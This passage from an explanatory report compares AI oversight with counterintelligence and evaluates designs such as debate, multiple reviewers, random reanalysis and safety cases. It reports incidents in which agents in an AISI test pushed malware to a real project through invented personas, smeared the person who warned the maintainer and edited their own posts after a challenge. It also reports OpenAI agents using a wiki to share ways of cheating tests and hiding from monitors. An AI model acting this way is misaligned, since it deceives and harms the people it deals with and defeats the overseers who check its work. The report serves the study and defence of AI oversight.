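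*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments and found that about three-quarters appealed to outside sources such as laws or research. The AI's comments claimed authority more often than arguments written by people on the forum, and relied less on personal experience. However, Jaidka and Ahmed already knew which comments came from the AI, and did not test whether these differences could be used to identify unknown AI accounts.

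### A maintainer who said no

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge. To measure what the models could do, it let them use the internet and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

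In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public had suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. SC Media reports that an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the proposal contained malware. The agent then tried to discredit Demir through another false account.

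Like the analysts in the farming-data trial, the maintainer was reviewing an AI's work, but unlike them had an independent warning. The code could also be tested, and the agent's arguments could not make malware harmless. AISI nevertheless says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI's own staff found out separately, through general security monitoring. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff started reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They found all 19 actions by searching the records of all 122 runs. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and has since begun to introduce some.

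When someone challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that an agent can therefore help create and alter the evidence that investigators later use. AISI's own logs mattered because public comments on the project were not an independent record of what the agent had done.

### Spam on a forgotten wiki

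In 2026, OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a German-language programming site that anyone could edit, into a message board. Until then, the site had received about 20 edits in ten years. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents exchanged tips on cheating in tests OpenAI was giving them and on hiding from human monitors.

A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June but took them for spam and did not learn what they were for. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but a name on an open wiki proves little about who is using it.

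SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers from a group called the Nightingale collective rebuilt the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history in late August and found roughly 17,000 posts. The activity had stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses, so the researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, after the press had reported it, but did not say when it had learned of it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

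If the agents steered anyone, it was most likely OpenAI's evaluators, because successful cheating would make a test result misleading. The reports describe the agents' messages rather than altered results, so it is unclear whether this happened.

Outsiders could investigate because the wiki was public. Nolan recounts that in July another group of OpenAI's agents coordinated through one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services before attacking the company Hugging Face. Outside researchers could examine that episode only on OpenAI's terms, which limited them to roughly a week of activity and a few days at its offices.

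### Habits from training and actions towards a goal

GPT-4o's flattery and the agents' false identities both misled people, but they probably had different causes. OpenAI's explanation is that the model was rewarded for answers people liked, which doesn't require it to have planned the flattery. Sharma and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a preference model, which predicts human ratings for use in training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

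The agents in AISI's test were trying to complete a task, and they changed their behavior when someone got in the way. One edited its posts after being challenged. On DseWiki, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created backup pages with names starting with "ZZZ". A habit such as flattery would not adapt in this way.

Researchers disagree about how much to read into the agents' behaviour. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, is more worried because agents from several developers have taken unauthorised routes when those looked useful.

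AISI's report partly supports both. Mistakes in some prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but it also broke the rules in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. It is still unclear when it understood it was dealing with real people.

The Reddit accounts don't fit either description, since the Zurich researchers chose the goal and concealed the author.

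### Who raised the alarm

| Case | Who was affected | Who noticed, and when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | Some testers before release; OpenAI within three days of it | Testers' impressions, then usage and feedback |
| Claude conversations | Users with false beliefs or regretted actions | Some users soon afterwards; researchers in a later study | Regret, then statistics |
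| Reddit accounts | People debating their opinions | Reddit caught some accounts; users learned after at least five months | Account checks, then the researchers' disclosure |
| AISI test | A maintainer, who wasn't persuaded | The maintainer and an outsider; AISI within about three days | The code itself; network traffic |
| DseWiki | A moderator and possibly OpenAI's evaluators | The moderator on 2 June; outside researchers in late August | Unwanted pages, then the edit history |

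The affected people were best at noticing the effect when they had something specific to react to, such as malicious code, unwanted pages or a message that started a quarrel. They were worse at noticing it when the effect was a belief they now held. Logs were decisive at AISI and on the wiki, but only after something else had given people a reason to read them. Statistical analysis revealed the link between false beliefs and good ratings, which no single user could have seen, but too late to help the people in those conversations. It also could not identify which of them would have held the same belief anyway.

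### The number nobody knows

Like the spy histories, these incidents can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. AISI staff found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but that figure doesn't measure what share of such actions its monitoring catches. The institute is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Within days of the first report, outside researchers had added ten more websites like DseWiki to the count, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A group of volunteers said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Much of this is unconfirmed, some sites may be false alarms, and nobody has linked most of the new ones to a particular company.

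Two independent searches would allow a rough estimate of how many sites both had missed. Suppose one group finds 20 sites, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's sites. If it also found half of all sites, the total is 30, and both groups missed five. The estimate is too low if the groups look in the same places or follow each other's leads, and it leaves out any message board on a company's private servers.

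## Which oversight designs hold up against these failure rates?

An organisation that oversees AI can't measure how often it detects steering in ordinary use, so it has to choose its methods using failure rates from experiments and from the history of espionage. The espionage cases are useful only to the extent that an AI system resembles a spy.

### The case for AI counterintelligence

Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, argued on the website Lawfare in June 2026 that the resemblance is close enough to justify a new kind of job. Two months earlier, the CIA's deputy director had said that AI co-workers would soon help the agency's analysts draft key judgments.

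Counterintelligence becomes relevant to AI when an institution gives a system access and discretion, lets it influence what people see, and can't easily inspect how it works. Wrong answers are a problem of accuracy, and break-ins through faulty software are a problem of cybersecurity, so neither would concern Graves's proposed counterintelligence officers. She compares the system's position to that of Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while running the anti-Soviet section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Philby could shape what his colleagues believed about the Soviets as well as steal secrets. An AI agent that summarises reports before an analyst reads them has similar influence, even if it has no motive to misuse that influence.

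The officers would work for the agency, not for the company that built the model. They would track which data each agent had used and which reports it had helped to write, compare its behaviour in routine and high-stakes work, and vet it again periodically. If an agent proved unreliable, they would work out which past judgments to reopen.

Graves doesn't estimate how often this would work. Two of her main examples, Ames and Hanssen, spied for years despite their agencies' checks, so these cases are better evidence of a serious problem than of counterintelligence's ability to solve it.

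*Espionage in Our AI Future*, which the CIA's journal published in March 2026, considers how AI could help validate human sources. Its author, the former case officer Thomas Mulligan, cites a model that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory by analysing their faces. He expects it to do worse in the field, but even 98% would be too low for screening. In the National Research Council's example of ten spies among 10,000 employees, only about 5% of the people the model flagged would be spies.

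Mulligan also warns that sources can use AI to fabricate intelligence. A language model can turn real names, office structures and a source's past reports into consistent new stories, which used to take unusual skill. More broadly, he argues that a message is partly evidence and partly persuasion, and the receiver can't separate the two. As senders get better at persuasion, receivers should therefore give less weight to how convincing a message is. The same applies to an overseer reading a well-written report that they can't check.

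### What an overseer can do that a handler cannot

An overseer can rerun an AI system on the same records with different instructions. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The cooperative could do the same by telling one copy of its agent that the advisory service probably works and another that it probably doesn't. If both copies recommended extending the service, the reviewer would have some evidence that the recommendation didn't depend on the agent's starting belief.

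The comparison has to cover everything the reviewer relies on. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, researchers told agents to look for the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. One agent's numerical estimates hardly changed, but it now declared the hypothesis supported in nearly all its written conclusions. Comparing only the numbers would have missed that change.

An overseer can also test an agent's explanation by changing the task. Suppose the agent says it measures crop per hectare because the cooperative cares about using land well. The overseer could give it altered records in which that measure makes the service look bad. If the agent then switches to crop per dollar, its stated reason was probably not the real one. The overseer would need to repeat the test several times, because models sometimes change their answers for no obvious reason.

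Researchers can also partly inspect a model's internal activity. The tools still get many details wrong, but Graves argues that an institution will later find it hard to defend choosing not to inspect a system when it could have.

### Scale and shared faults

The volume of reports makes an AI harder to oversee than a spy. A spy usually reports to one handler, while one model can write reports for thousands of reviewers on the same day. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 honest reports would raise 1,000 false alarms.

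All copies of a model may also share the same fault, so they can agree without anyone arranging it, unlike the CIA's sources in Cuba. When Herdağdelen and colleagues didn't assign their agent a side, it made the same choices in 91% of runs, so running it again would usually have confirmed its first answer. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned such false consensus could also make AI safety reviews less independent.

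Scale can help the overseer. A bias too small to see in one report may be obvious across ten thousand, and a developer who finds a fault in one copy knows to check all the others for it.

### One person who approves the work

For years, the FBI relied mainly on James Smith to judge Katrina Leung. An organisation does something similar when it has one person approve or reject an AI agent's proposals.

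The newsletter *The AI Architect* reports that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission, and that in August 2026 Anthropic made a mode without that step the default on several plans. A perfect approver would also have approved 93% of the requests if 93% were harmless, so the rate doesn't show that users were careless. Judging their oversight requires the share of harmful requests they approved, which can't be calculated from the overall approval rate.

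*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this arrangement to *consultancy*, an experimental setup in which a judge hears from only one AI adviser. When researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges do worse than when they hear two advisers debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A good system would be wrong much less than half the time, so these experiments show how people handle bad advice but not how often an approver would be right in ordinary work.

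The paper's own approach gives the person a series of checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If those rates were 20% and 10%, a false claim would survive one round at most 30% of the time and three independent rounds at most 2.7% of the time. These rates are only illustrative, and somebody would have to measure both for each kind of work. The rounds also wouldn't be independent if the same misunderstanding affected all of them.

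### Warned or trained reviewers

Organisations could brief AI reviewers the way intelligence services brief their staff on how opponents operate. General warnings, like the one Salvi and colleagues gave shoppers, have had little effect so far. Warnings that named a specific tactic during the conversation worked better, though mostly in experiments where the researchers already knew what the chatbot was doing.

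A more ambitious proposal is to use AI to discover manipulative techniques before people meet them in practice. Developers would reward one AI for persuading volunteers of both true and false statements. A second AI would look for techniques that were more common when the statement was false and describe them clearly enough for a person to recognise. Human overseers would practise spotting them, and small detector models would look for them in ordinary use. Developers would repeat the process with each new generation of models.

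Even a real warning sign might be weak evidence. Suppose 5% of reports are misleading, and a technique is three times as common in misleading reports as in honest ones. By Bayes' rule, a report that uses the technique has about a 14% chance of being misleading. That might justify another check, but not rejecting the report.

The proposal also requires developers to know which statements were false, but many of the judgments that overseers make have no single right answer. For example, crop per hectare and crop per dollar are both defensible measures, so an AI trained to recognise lies might see nothing wrong with choosing either. Developers could instead assign the agent a side to favour. They would then know which side it was pushing even if neither was wrong, and reviewers could practise identifying that side.

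Reviewers would also have to keep learning, because knowing how one agent finds a favourable answer may not help with another. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, agents told to search for support each changed a different set of analytical decisions. Across 193 decisions, the correlation between different agents' changes was −0.06, which is practically zero.

Critics of the proposal worry that it would give criminals and propagandists a catalogue of effective manipulation techniques, and that later models could learn from that catalogue. Closer scrutiny also leaves less time to finish the work, as it did for the experts in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*.

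### Five reviewers instead of one

Suppose each reviewer notices steering 14.6% of the time, the share of shoppers who reported bias when the chatbot hid its intent. If five reviewers notice independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.146)⁵ ≈ 55%.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because reviewers who read the same report lack the same information. Suppose one steered report in five contains a clue that 73% of people would spot, and the other four contain none. Each reviewer still notices 14.6% of the steered reports, but five reviewers together notice only about 20%. If all five react identically to the same cues, they notice no more than one reviewer would.

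More reviewers also raise more false alarms. The table is based on the assumptions that 5% of reports are steered and that each reviewer wrongly suspects 10% of clean reports, roughly the share of shoppers who reported bias when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first.

| Rule for flagging a report | Steered reports flagged | Clean reports flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
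| One reviewer suspects it | 14.6% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Any of five independent reviewers suspects it | 54.6% | 41.0% | 6.6% |
| At least two of five independent reviewers suspect it | 15.7% | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| Any of five identical reviewers suspects it | 14.6% | 10.0% | 7.1% |

Flagging a report when any reviewer is suspicious catches much more steering, but it also flags 41% of clean reports, and its flags are slightly less likely to be correct than a single reviewer's. Requiring two suspicious reviewers loses most of the benefit. These results depend heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If each reviewer's rate were 2%, five independent reviewers would flag about 10% of clean reports under the any-reviewer rule, and 23% of their flags would be correct.

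The five CIA officers who voted on Zhomov had this problem because they all read the same messages from one man. An organisation would probably gain more by giving each reviewer different evidence, such as the report, the agent's log or an outside analysis, than by asking more people to read the report.

### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each debater benefits from exposing what the other has left out. At the cooperative, an agent arguing against the advisory service would have had a strong reason to mention the eleven unfavourable analyses.

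The CIA ended up judging an accidental debate when the defectors Golitsyn and Nosenko gave rival accounts. The agency heard both men but took years to decide whom to believe, so a debate helps only if the judge can tell which side has the better evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested several kinds of debate on 507 people. The questions concerned unfamiliar technologies, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

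Debate looks better than a single adviser, but the two groups started with different accuracy. A group that starts at 41.3% can gain almost nine points if its members drop their beliefs and guess at random between two answers, without learning which is correct. The people who read debates were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

The judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who judged debates alone with those who went on to discuss them in groups. After the debate, about 61% of them were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An overseer could therefore accept the confident judgments and send the rest for another check, though about a quarter of the confident judgments would be wrong.

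Voting that gave more weight to confident answers produced the highest accuracy. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Most of that gain probably came from the debate itself, since individuals answering alone after it were right about 61% of the time. Discussing the question in a group did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Discussing or voting did not make panels of three or seven AI judges significantly more accurate. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon their initial answer if it was true than if it was false. The judges were older models that already knew most of the answers, so newer models on harder questions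 might behave differently.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that debate often failed to beat simple methods in early tests of reading comprehension. It proposes that the two AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to smaller points that a weak judge can check. At the cooperative, the two systems might agree that the recommendation depends on whether large farms count for more than small ones, and leave that question to the members.

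Developers can also use debate during training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument before deciding how to reward the answer. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that training with debate can reduce reward hacking, but also that debaters can learn to exploit the judge. If the debaters are copies of one model, both may overlook the same thing, and then neither will mention it to the judge.

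### Writing down a judgment first

A reviewer can record a judgment before seeing the system's view, the kind of commitment Nosenko's critics never made. IT之家 reports that the Anthropic researchers recommend a similar approach, in which agents either ask for the user's position first or present the strongest case for both sides.

A record doesn't stop the reviewer from changing that judgment, and analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues often disagreed with the agent at first and then switched to its side. The record may therefore be more useful to the reviewer's manager, who can check how often reviewers switch and whether they nearly always move towards the agent. Some of those switches will be improvements, so the manager would also need to look at the reasons for them.

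A form that listed the four choices would help reviewers who might not think of them, as long as the agent didn't write it.

### A source the system cannot influence

Outside information exposed most of the controlled sources in intelligence history. Mulligan gives a modern example of how two sources can cover each other's weaknesses. If an opponent generates ten fake phone calls for every real one, interception reveals what each caller said but not which calls were real. A human agent might know that a call took place but not what was said.

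For an AI overseer, the second source could be a person or program that works from the original data. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a partial version of this. Its agent runs each analysis with established statistical software, in a notebook that the user can rerun to see where every number came from. This protects against invented results, but the cooperative's reviewer already had that protection from rerunning the code. An AI critic also looks for gaps, but the same agent system runs both the critic and the analysis, so they may share blind spots.

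A stronger check would have somebody independent list the sixteen defensible analyses, choose four at random and run them. Suppose the cooperative extends the service only if at least three of the four are favourable. Five of the sixteen favour it, so the chance of passing is

(10 × 11 + 5) / 1,820 ≈ 6%.

There are 1,820 ways to choose four analyses from sixteen. Of those, 110 include exactly three of the five favourable analyses and 5 include four. The check would therefore stop the agent's selective report about 94% of the time.

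The same rule would also wrongly reject the service about 14% of the time if thirteen of the sixteen analyses favoured it. But the cooperative could then run the other twelve analyses, a more accurate follow-up that the polygraph lacks.

The calculation works only because somebody can list the reasonable alternatives and has the resources to run them. If that person asks another copy of the agent for the list, the calculation is no longer an independent source. The reviewer also has to trust the result. In an earlier experiment, AI judges confirmed the facts themselves but then deferred to a nonexistent expert.

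### Assigned leans as a routine test

An organisation could use the coin flips from the Anthropic trial in its ordinary oversight. It would occasionally tell its agent to argue for a randomly chosen option, then check whether reviewers chose that option more often. If they approved option A 60% of the time when the agent argued for it and 50% of the time when the agent argued for B, the agent's influence would have changed about ten decisions in a hundred.

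Intelligence services similarly use marked documents to trace influence they can't observe directly. Unlike the FBI's staged approach to Brian Kelley, this test has an innocent result that is clear in advance. If the agent isn't influencing the reviewers, they will decide the same way, on average, whichever side it takes.

The test needs roughly 400 decisions under each lean to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more if the same few people make most of the decisions. The 72-point effect in the trial was large enough to detect with only 50 analysts.

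An organisation that runs this test is steering its own reviewers, so it should tell them that such tests happen, and either use past cases or delay the decisions until someone else has reviewed them. The test measures how far people follow the agent. To learn which way the agent leans in ordinary use, the organisation would have to run it separately without an assigned side. The results also can't show which particular decisions the agent changed. Herdağdelen and colleagues say that experts will need ways to measure their deference and to recognise it, and this method only measures it.

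### Repeated vetting

Graves wants agencies to vet AI systems repeatedly, as they do with employees with security clearances. People change after their first interview, and so do models when developers update them, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Ames passed two polygraphs, which suggests that repeating a weak test on a person may add little. An AI system is easier to retest because evaluators can run thousands of varied cases and compare the results with its behaviour in real work. But good results on a familiar test may mean only that the developer has fixed the behaviour it tests for. Graves notes that Anthropic reported in May 2026 a blackmail rate near zero for one newer model, after many earlier models had threatened people in staged tests, and she warns against treating this as the end of the problem.

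A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. Vetting is therefore more informative if the tests resemble ordinary work and change each time, and if someone also examines a random sample of what the system did outside the tests.

### Records for reopening decisions

After Ames's arrest, the CIA had to find out which reports had come from controlled sources. An organisation that discovers a fault in an AI system has the same task. Graves points out that a developer can repair the model but can't withdraw the decisions people made with its help. The organisation therefore needs to know which reports each version of the system influenced and who relied on them.

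Overseers need more than an agent's final report. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents could reach different conclusions from identical data in high-stakes tasks, and argues that overseers should examine how an agent reached its conclusion. An agent also should not control the log of its own work, because the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test edited its earlier public posts after someone challenged it.

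Nobody will read every log, so organisations may audit a random sample. If 1% of a system's records contain steering, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such record. If 0.1% do, the chance falls to 10%. Detection rates will be lower than this because auditors can miss the steering in a record they read.

A reviewer who learns of the steering may still stand by the original choice, as most of the bookshop's customers did. When a decision is reopened, a new reviewer with an independent analysis should therefore make it.

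### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a system in a particular setting carries an acceptable risk. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for systems that might manipulate employees of the company developing them. The company could argue that the system cannot manipulate people successfully, that the company's safeguards would control any attempt, or that the system is trustworthy enough not to try.

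An inability argument requires tests on people. As an example of a suitable standard, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if the system never succeeded, reaching that confidence would take about 4,600 independent attempts at each task, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ is about 1%. The bookshop experiment had fewer than half that many people. The system might also underperform on purpose during the tests. The argument has already failed for ordinary steering, since current models influence both shoppers and professional analysts.

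A control argument relies on several layers of protection against a system that might try to manipulate people. Monitors look for manipulation, other systems reword messages or question the claims in them, and limits on access reduce the harm that one deceived employee can do. Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a message is unlikely to stop deception, because the misleading content remains, just as the cooperative's report would still be selective if it were reworded.

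To test these safeguards, the company would train a substitute model to manipulate either volunteers or small AI models that stand in for employees. The results apply to real use only if the volunteers are at least as easy to influence as the most easily influenced employee, and the substitute is at least as manipulative as the real system. The company would have to defend both assumptions, and the second gets harder to defend as systems improve.

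Dassanayake and colleagues think the current evidence for trustworthiness arguments is largely insufficient. These arguments are also about what a system would try to do, so they might not cover steering that is only a habit from training. A control argument can cover both deliberate and habitual steering if the company tests for selective reporting as well as deliberate manipulation.

### The designs compared

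No design here has a measured detection rate for steering in ordinary use. On the available figures, the designs that depend on people noticing steering are the weakest. Independent reanalysis holds up best where somebody can list the alternatives, because it doesn't require anyone to suspect steering. Assigned leans can show an organisation how much it needs independent reanalysis, and records limit the damage when other checks fail.

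| Design | Nearest counterpart in intelligence | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human approver | A handler judging his own source | Judges with one AI adviser did not improve (51% to 49%) | The system supplies most of the evidence |
| Warned or trained reviewers | Security briefings | General warnings did little; specific ones helped | Training may need an answer key |
| Several reviewers | The CIA's votes on Zhomov | Five notice between 15% and 55% of steering in the worked example | Shared blind spots and more false alarms |
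| Debate | Rival defectors | People improved from 41% to 58%; AI judges had mixed results | Both debaters may leave out the same thing |
| Recording a judgment first | Stating predictions in advance | Analysts still switched towards the agent's side | It reveals a switch but doesn't prevent it |
| An independent second source | Defectors and outside files | It exposed most controlled sources; random reanalysis stops 94% of selective reports in the worked example | Cost, and the need for a list of alternatives |
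| Routine assigned leans | Marked documents | Fifty analysts were enough to reveal a 72-point effect | It can't identify which decisions changed |
| Repeated vetting | Renewing security clearances | Ames passed two polygraphs, but AI systems allow far more tests | The system may recognise the test |
| Records for reopening decisions | Damage assessments | Staff at the UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in their logs | Somebody must first have a reason to look |
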